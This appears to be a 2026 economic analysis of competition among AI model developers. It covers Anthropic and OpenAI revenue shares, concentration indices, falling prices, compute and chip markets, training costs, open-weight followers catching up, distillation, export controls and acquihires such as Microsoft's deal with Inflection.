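Not all the models on a leaderboard are independent of one another. Multiverse Computing adapted its Quasar 438B from Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Nex AGI built Nex-N2-Pro on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. An adaptation could inherit flaws from the original. Separate developers can also share owners and suppliers. Amazon, which trains its own models, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

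A high ranking is also a poor predictor of whether a developer will last. Only five of the ten highest-scoring developers at the end of 2023 were still in Epoch's top ten in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Mistral had fallen from third to thirteenth. The Chinese start-up 01.AI was fourth at the end of 2023, a tenth of a point ahead of Google. Epoch's 2026 table lists no Yi model from 01.AI released after March 2024, while Google took the lead twice in 2025.

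## Shares of revenue, prices and control of computing power

In 2023, ChatGPT led rival chatbots in estimated website visits, a measure Vipra and Korinek used because they had no sales figures. By late 2026, sales figures of uneven quality were available for the two largest independent developers. By most of these figures, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had fallen behind Anthropic.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI

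OpenAI and Anthropic usually give their revenue as annualised revenue, or run rate, which projects sales from a recent month or quarter over a year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI newsletter). Anthropic's share prospectus put its run rate at about $81 billion at the end of October, according to a CNBC report relayed in the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to anonymous *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini 2026).

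The table treats OpenAI and Anthropic as the only companies in the market. For the first two dates, OpenAI's figure is You and Bye's combined total minus Anthropic's figure.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share | HHI of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1bn | about $6bn | 14% | about 7,600 |
| End of 2025 | $9bn | $21bn | 30% | 5,800 |
| August 2026 | $65bn | $40bn | 62% | 5,280 |
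| October–November 2026 | $81bn | $50bn | 62% | 5,280 |
| The same, with OpenAI on Anthropic's accounting | $81bn | $70bn | 54% | 5,030 |

The lead changed hands some time in the first seven months of 2026, but the index barely reflects this because it depends on the size of the shares, not who holds them. A 30–70 split and a 62–38 split give similar values. The change in lead counts against the prediction that an early leader would keep its position if it kept spending, because OpenAI kept spending. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

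Anthropic and OpenAI record revenue differently, which affects the last row. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that the $70 billion figure widely reported in September was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two. 董, in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, relays a Bloomberg report that investors who tried the conversion themselves decided they lacked the information to do it accurately.

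A rough check in the other direction is to reduce Anthropic's revenue by the share it gives up. The news site Wallstreetcn reported in a September headline that Anthropic depended on Amazon and Google for 47 per cent of its revenue and gave up 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic's listing website gives revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Deducting 16 per cent from all of it, which may be too much, leaves $14.3 billion. That is still more than OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter, which was $10 billion according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

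Finance professors distrust run rates, partly because they are so much higher than the revenue a company books for the year. Anthropic's run rate passed $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion. Fast growth alone would produce a gap like that. A company whose run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $9 billion over twelve months takes in about $3.6 billion, so Anthropic's actual revenue was, if anything, higher than such growth would imply.

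Nearly everyone who supplied these figures had an interest in them. Anthropic published its results while selling shares, although it could be sued for misstating its revenue in a prospectus. OpenAI's quarterly figure comes from one unnamed person, who passed on what the company told investors while it was trying to raise $20 billion.

### Google, users and tokens

Google's share of revenue is hard to estimate because its parent company, Alphabet, does not report Gemini's revenue. The nearest figure is the revenue of Google Cloud, which rose 103 per cent in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure includes storage, databases and the computing power that Google rents to Anthropic, so Anthropic's growth accounts for part of Google's.

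Google has caught up a good deal in consumer use. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts that at 350 million more than a year earlier. ChatGPT's early lead in web visits is therefore a poor guide to consumer use now. But user counts can't be converted into market shares, because many people use more than one chatbot, and someone who opens Gemini once a month for free counts as much as someone who pays and uses it all day.

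Revenue has shifted toward business customers. Anthropic says that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with it over the previous twelve months, over 12 times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI told *Fortune* that its revenue run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Neither figure measures market share, and each company chose a figure that favored it.

Tokens are another possible measure. Rijo reports that programmers sent and received nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's paid service in October, up 40 per cent in three months. That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month. Forlini reports that Google's new Neon model also gained share in late November on OpenRouter, the marketplace whose data Demirer and colleagues studied, though OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most.

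### An index for the whole market

The index of about 5,000 covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. For a wider market, You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that annual generative AI sales were approaching $200 billion. Based on the August figures, Anthropic had 32.5 per cent of those sales and OpenAI had 20 per cent. The squares of these two shares add up to 1,456.

The division of the other 47.5 per cent among sellers is unknown. If hundreds of small sellers share it, it adds almost nothing to the index. If no other seller is bigger than OpenAI, it adds most when two companies have 20 per cent each and a third has 7.5, which brings the total to 2,313. The index for generative AI sales in August 2026 was therefore between about 1,460 and 2,310. The American threshold for a highly concentrated market, 1,800, falls inside that range, so these figures don't show whether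 the market is over it.

The true value is probably towards the upper end of the range or above it. A $200 billion total may well include companies that build products on other firms' models. If a coding app collects $100 and pays Anthropic $60 of it, that $60 counts twice. Removing the double counting would shrink the total and raise the developers' shares.

The market is more clearly concentrated if it is defined narrowly. In November, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else on the Artificial Analysis index. If an authority treated those three as the whole market for frontier models, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be at least 3,333, whatever Google earns. If Google's model sales matched OpenAI's $50 billion, the HHI would be about 3,530.

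### Falling prices and rising bills

Concentrated sellers can usually keep prices up, but foundation model developers have not, at least by the usual measures. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for text models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly half each year. Prices fell for coding and agents as well as for simpler uses. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall more than 300-fold over the 27 months the OECD measured, compared with the fivefold fall in the OECD's index.

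Both can be right, because the OECD tracks token prices across the models on sale, while Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. When a small new model matches last year's best, the cost of that performance falls sharply. A customer who always wants the newest model sees much less of that drop.

Neither figure shows whether the leaders have pricing power, the ability to charge well above running costs. Running costs have fallen too, and Anthropic advertises a more than fourfold gain in computing efficiency on its listing website. A developer whose running costs fall by three quarters can halve its prices and still widen its margin. Profits are a better guide, though they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter, but Mills notes that the figure excluded staff pay in shares. *OpenAI's Revenue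 Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, more than its revenue. Operating losses usually include the cost of developing the next model, so OpenAI could still be charging more than it costs to run the current one.

The best sign of pricing power is how much customers will pay for a small advantage. On the October leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 at its most expensive setting scored three points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol and cost about eight times as much per task. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion that month. But the premium may last only as long as the advantage. OpenAI's sales stalled after early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one tester told programmers to use Opus 5.5 instead. The prediction that frontier developers could charge well above running costs looks partly right,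 for whichever developer is ahead.

Customers' total bills have gone up despite the price cuts, because spending is price multiplied by tokens and AI agents use enormous numbers of tokens. A chatbot answers once. An agent works in steps, and a simple one sends the whole record of its work back to the model before each new step. If every step adds *t* tokens to the record, a job of *k* steps makes the model process

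*t* × *k*(*k* + 1)/2

tokens in all. Suppose a single answer takes 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 2 cents. Prices then fall by 80 per cent, to $2 per million, and the customer switches to an agent that takes 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each. The agent processes 10.1 million tokens, and the bill is $20.20, about a thousand times higher. Developers generally discount text that the model has already processed, so real bills grow more slowly, but the direction is the same.

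The combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If prices kept falling at the pace the OECD reported, their customers' use, adjusted for quality, must have grown more than fivefold in that time.

### Chips, clouds and capital spending

Sales of chips and cloud computing are at least as concentrated as sales of models. The OECD's 2026 brief still uses 2023 shares for both markets. Nvidia had 90 per cent of the GPU market, which alone gives a concentration index of at least 8,100. The three largest cloud providers had 74 per cent of the cloud market, and the squares of their shares add up to at least 1,825, however the 74 per cent was divided. Both markets were therefore over the American threshold even without counting the smaller firms.

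The Nvidia figure overstates the company's share of AI computing because it excludes Google's own AI chips, which are not GPUs. Anthropic gets its computing systems from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which gives it some choice of supplier, but two of the four also train rival models.

Newer spending figures suggest that a few firms will keep control of this layer. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, a rise of 65 per cent. Not all of that is for AI, but the forecast is more than three times Exponential View's estimate of annual customer spending on generative AI. Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

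Developers have committed to buying from these suppliers for years ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Jensen 2.0*, an analyst's newsletter, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. At their latest run rates, that is 11 years of sales for Anthropic and 15 for OpenAI. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told *Fortune*, which would cover less than three years of cash burn at the 2026 rate. A developer with commitments this large needs either very fast growth or patient investors, and many of its investors are also its suppliers.

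### The Anthropic listing and who owns what

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. The offering was for 980 million shares worth $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion goes to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Trading on Nasdaq was due to begin the next day. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion once its banks took up an option on extra shares. Anthropic's banks have a similar option, which would bring its total to about $93.5 billion.

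Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD were among a group of technology companies that agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's public offering, almost a third of the total. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) also lists TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Amazon and Google already held stakes worth more than $100 billion each. So Anthropic's owners now include companies that design and manufacture its chips and the cloud companies that run them, and some of the money they invest will come back to them as payment for computing.

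When a company drops Gemini for Claude, Google loses a customer, but its stake in Anthropic gains value, it sells Anthropic more computing power, and it takes a cut if the customer buys Claude through Google Cloud. Google may still compete hard, since Gemini also protects its search business, but an HHI calculated as if Google and Anthropic were unrelated rivals will understate market concentration. Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, has now also invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. The 2023 forecast that developers would become more closely tied to large technology companies has held up better than almost any other.

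According to the prospectus, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the loss came from changes in the value of its convertible notes and derivatives. Convertible notes are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, so the company's debt to them grows on paper as the shares become more valuable. That part of the loss is weak evidence about whether selling Claude is profitable.

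Company valuations, which Vipra and Korinek used in 2023 as a stand-in for market share, are no more reliable for that purpose now. Parekh reported that Anthropic was worth $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and about $1.2 trillion a week later, which is below its value at the offering price. Forlini reported that the shares were 45 per cent above the offering price on 4 December. These reports are hard to reconcile, and neither would show Anthropic's market share.

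### More developers, same concentration

The OECD's count of developers rose from 9 to 47 in a little over two years. If each of the 38 newcomers had sales of $100 million a year, which would be a success for most start-ups, together they would have $3.8 billion, less than 2 per cent of a $200 billion market. Anthropic and OpenAI added $75 billion to their combined run rate in eight months. Newcomers of that size give customers more choice and can push prices down, but they hardly change how revenue is divided.

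New developers can strengthen the companies that supply chips and servers. Every newcomer needs chips and somewhere to run them, and most will rent from the same few cloud providers. Even a free open-weight model earns money for a cloud provider when a customer runs it on rented servers. Amazon, which released its first open model, Ergo, in early December 2026, also rents out servers.

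## Training costs and the entry of open-weight developers

New developers kept arriving after 2023 even though training a leading model became far more expensive. That cost has risen every year, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's, has fallen every year. Vipra and Korinek based their forecast on the rising cost, but a newcomer content to match last year's leader pays the falling one.

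### Two costs moving in opposite directions

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the cost of the final training run for up to 45 models, each among the ten trained with the most computation at its release. They added the energy bill to the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. This cost has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. In the writer Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. That is closer to a doubling each year. Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, so a company may have done a more expensive run that nobody outside it knows about.

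Training computation has grown faster than training spending because chips became cheaper per operation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the second cost falls. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the method that now underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

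*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training computation, *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the training method. If researchers raise *b* by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation.

The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe, so differences within a generation come mostly from computation. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

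That estimate is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply a fall of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies 20-fold. The error in each means the rate could be anywhere from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the third result but had no strong reason to drop it. Using only models with the best training methods of their time, they got a central estimate of ninefold.

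### A follower with a tenth of the budget

Suppose a leader spends $300 million training its best model, a follower always has a tenth as much to spend, and both budgets grow 2.4-fold a year. If the price of computation stays the same, the cost of matching the leader's original model falls by a factor of six each year.

| Months later | Leader's budget | Follower's budget | Cost of matching the leader's original model |
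|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300m | $30m | $300m |
| 6 | $465m | $46m | $122m |
| 10.4 | $639m | $64m | $64m |
| 12 | $720m | $72m | $50m |

The follower can afford the leader's old level after a little over ten months. More generally, if the leader's budget is *r* times the follower's, the delay in years is

*t* = ln *r* / (ln *a* + ln *g*)

where *a* is the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability and *g* is the yearly growth in the budgets. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of *r*, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget is only about 21 months behind, and one with half of it is three months behind.

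The delay for a developer with a tenth of the budget is 32 months at the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, where algorithms do not improve, and six months at the top. Cheaper chips also shorten the delay. The central estimate drops to eight months if the calculation uses the fivefold growth in computation instead of the 2.4-fold growth in spending.

Two assumptions favour the follower: that it knows the leader's methods, and that those methods work equally well in a small training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. If Davidson is right, a small run gains less from the same discovery and the real delay is longer.

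Even on these assumptions, following gets more expensive over time. A developer that stays exactly one year behind spends about a fourteenth of the leader's current budget (6 × 2.4 = 14.4), or $21 million when the leader spends $300 million. Three years later, the leader would be spending $4.1 billion and the follower $288 million. Rising costs could still reduce the number of developers, as Korinek and Vipra feared, unless the followers' income grows as fast as their costs.

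### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called V3 on 26 December 2024. It had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.8 million GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, it put the cost at about $5.6 million. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as many GPU hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. He thought V3 performed about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

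DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was the rental value of the chips for one successful training run. It excluded earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the cost of buying the chips. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert warned against judging the cost of frontier models by that figure in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, later measured how much such figures leave out. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending on computing for research when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training each company's released models.

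| Developer | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | $480m |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216m | 12.3% | $27m |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | $32m |

If DeepSeek's final run took a similar share, its research computing for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. Outside estimates for V3 ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

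In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason through a problem before answering. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. CTV News reported that its release led investors to sell technology shares because they feared that cheap models would threaten the leading developers and Nvidia. That September DeepSeek reported in the journal *Nature* that the extra training for R1 had cost $294,000 on 512 chips, a figure that excludes the cost of training V3.

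Some commentators confused the cost of training the best model of the day with the cost of matching one already released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in 2024 that training a new model could come to cost more than $100 billion. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated DeepSeek's $294,000 as a refutation, but Amodei was talking about the best models, and DeepSeek had matched a model that OpenAI had already released. R1's cost is therefore not evidence for or against his forecast, which still looks far too high for now because the most expensive known runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

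DeepSeek's result was still remarkable. Epoch AI found the reported computation for V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plausible and attributed its efficiency to better algorithms. Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much computation and did significantly worse on benchmarks. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the computation needed should have fallen by a factor of about two in the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and V3, and the top of their range is a factor of five. V3 used 11 times less computation than Llama 3.1 405B, which suggests both that DeepSeek was very good and that Meta was well behind the best available methods.

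In November 2025, Lambert wrote that some Chinese companies had begun building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many of them got close to the best open-weight models in six months (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### How followers learn from leaders

Followers have since done better than their budgets would suggest. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent more still. With less than a tenth of OpenAI's budget, Z.ai should be at least eight to ten months behind. Yet *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks scores on the Artificial Analysis index, shows Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Part of the difference is that the leaders' computing bills include serving many more customers, but followers also save on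 research by copying.

The simplest way for a developer to lower its costs is to use published methods. Developers at the frontier run expensive experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn this from papers and rumours, or just from knowing that something is possible, so they expected followers to spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to show whether followers generally do this.

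*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress in training methods is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *R*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *R* is computing for experiments. By this formula, a company with the same staff as the leader and a tenth of the computing would progress at only 35 per cent of the leader's speed. It would fall further behind every year if it could not copy others' discoveries.

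Leading developers have therefore become careful about what they reveal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal evidence when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

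A follower can also learn from a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot. At 2 cents an exchange, the price of a 2,000-token answer at $10 per million tokens, 13 million exchanges would cost $260,000. Even at $1 each, they would cost $13 million, less than half of what MiniMax spent on final training runs.

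Other evidence of distillation is weaker. GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. DeepSeek has defended distillation as a cheap way to improve models, while US officials and AI executives have accused it of distilling OpenAI's models.

Experiments that Vipra and Korinek cited in 2023 suggested that distillation copies a strong model's style better than its range of abilities. Developers now apply it to models that are already strong. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, argues that distillation mainly closes the expensive last gap between a good model and a near-frontier one, and that Chinese developers' research, computing and engineering account for much of the rest. If so, distillation most helps companies that could already train a good model.

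The third shortcut is to start from weights that somebody else published. DeepSeek made some smaller versions of R1 by training Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. Adapting a model this way lets a small company offer a strong model without paying for pre-training.

Training after pre-training can add a great deal to a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic got the improvement largely from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. A company that downloads a good pre-trained model can try the same method.

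### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both repeatedly measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* focuses on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for several abilities. Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores for the figures dated 3 December 2026.

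| Date | Source | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall index | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall index | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American model | about 6 |

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, open-weight models had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 but were catching up. Epoch AI's larger estimate of the gap in October does not show a reversal, because the two organisations use different tests.

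The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. Developers can tune a model for public tests, so the private figure may be more accurate. In that analysis, the gap was smallest around R1's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead reports that the gap shrank from almost ten months at V3's release to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026.

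None of these estimates puts open-weight models ahead. Jamie Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated the shrinking lag and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka's figures for that day still put Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind. So Vipra and Korinek were right that the best closed models would stay ahead, and Sernau's prediction that open models would overtake them has not come true. But a lead of a few months is much smaller than a natural monopolist would normally have.

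The short lag before open-weight developers catch up also leaves little time to fix security problems. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 per release attacked. A leading developer can restrict who uses its most dangerous model, but that helps only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one.

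The companies releasing open weights have changed as well. Meta, which Sernau called the clear winner in 2023, has since turned to its Muse models and introduced the most capable of them in October 2026 without releasing the weights. The CMA and the FTC had worried about this kind of retreat. Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, and Amazon has replaced Meta as the leading American contributor. In its review of 2025, Interconnects described the open-weight field as far more crowded than the closed one, which had only four substantial providers.

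### What could shut followers out

Losing access to advanced chips is the most immediate threat to Chinese developers. Many of them rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad because American export rules prevent them from importing the best ones. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, November 2026). According to unnamed sources cited by *The Business Times* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely.

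Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind on release day. Suppose Moonshot is three months behind the leaders on the day it releases a model. If it releases one every six months, it is nine months behind just before the next release, and about six on average. With a year between releases, the maximum becomes 15 months and the average nine. Moonshot would still be close enough to interest many customers, though it might be too far behind to worry the leaders.

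The rule may be less effective than it looks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Smuggled supplies are unreliable, though, and Stewart also cites research that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. As of early December, Congress was considering stricter controls.

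American developers are also trying to stop distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Sequoia expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive but not to end it. That seems right, because a company selling answers to millions of customers has to find the few who collect them for training. Stricter checks could also hurt small American developers that rely on the same technique.

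China might restrict exports of its own models. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The controls would also not cover access through websites and programming interfaces. As drafted, the rules would probably not stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. A stricter final version would mostly hurt developers elsewhere that build on Chinese models.

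Money could be a bigger problem in the long run, since a company that gives away one model still has to pay for the next. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If frontier budgets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a company that wants to stay three months behind has to more than double its spending every year.

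### How much of a barrier is money?

Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models gave outsiders their first good information on how much compute a leading developer uses for training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and McCandlish both said that most of these models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

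Denain and Wu's method converts this into dollars. A common Nvidia training chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses 15 to 35 per cent of that capacity. At $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs between $120 million and $560 million, with a middle estimate of about $225 million. Newer chips would make it cheaper. Hundreds of companies and dozens of governments could afford that, and many Claude models used considerably less.

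But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A $225 million training run is about 2 per cent of that. The rest pays for serving customers and for experiments, through which Anthropic found the methods that make its training runs so cheap. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

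A newcomer with $225 million could therefore pay for a run as large as Anthropic's and still train a worse model, because it would not know the same methods. If Anthropic's methods are three times as efficient as a follower's, the delay formula adds another five months. Secrecy would then protect the leaders more than their training budgets do, but only until researchers changed jobs or rivals rediscovered the methods.

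The largest models may also be an exception. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 might have needed three times as much. On the same assumptions, that would cost roughly $700 million, still far less than Anthropic spends on computing in a month.

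## Start-ups absorbed by larger firms

Inflection AI raised more than $1.5 billion, about seven times what Z.ai spent on research computing in the year to mid-2025, but stopped competing at the frontier about two years after its founding. In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of its staff and paid for a licence to its technology, though Inflection was not sold and did not go bankrupt. Within five months Amazon and Google had made similar deals with two other developers.

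### How an acquihire works

An acquihire is a deal in which a larger firm hires a start-up's key staff without buying the company. Lawyers often call it a "reverse acquihire", because the older term meant buying a small company for its engineers. Fridman (2026) describes the usual steps in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*. The founders and engineers resign together, and the larger firm hires them immediately. It also pays the start-up a large fee for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and the start-up uses the fee to pay off its investors. The start-up survives as a separate company, but without most of the people who could improve its product. Some of these start-ups become little more than shells, and others find a new business.

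In an ordinary sale or stock market listing, every employee with shares gets something for them. In an acquihire, the larger firm and the founders choose which employees join the larger firm, and the shares of those who are not chosen often become worthless.

The structure also affects merger review. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before a large purchase of shares or assets, so the agencies can object before the businesses combine. The threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to the law firm Torys' briefing *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026). Microsoft paid Inflection almost five times that, but neither company filed a notice. Firms that make these deals generally hold that hiring people and licensing software is not a purchase.

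Fridman thinks they could lose that argument in court, because Microsoft in effect acquired Inflection's know-how, which is an asset like any other. Congress has closed a similar gap before. The Clayton Act of 1914 covered purchases of a rival's shares but not of its assets, and Congress extended it to assets in 1950. It is hard to decide which hires should count as mergers. Engineers are free to change jobs, and a rule that treats every group of recruits as a merger would discourage firms from competing for staff. Fridman suggests looking at how much money changes hands, how many people move, and whether the larger firm continues the start-up's work.

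### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Three start-ups that trained their own models made such deals in 2024.

| Developer | Larger firm | Date | Staff who moved | Payment | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft | March 2024 | Nearly all of about 70 | $650m | A company selling AI to businesses |
| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 | About two-thirds | Enough to repay investors | A smaller company building AI agents |
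| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | About 30 of 130 | Reportedly $2.7bn | A chatbot app that relies more on other firms' models |

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the researcher Karén Simonyan started Inflection in 2022 to build a personal chatbot called Pi. Pi attracted more than a million users, and investors valued the company at over $4 billion within about a year. Suleyman then left to run Microsoft AI, a new division, and took Simonyan and nearly all the staff with him. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue, or about $9 million per employee. The total was less than half of what Inflection had raised, so it could not by itself have repaid every investor in full. Microsoft was also an investor, so it may have recovered some of the fee.

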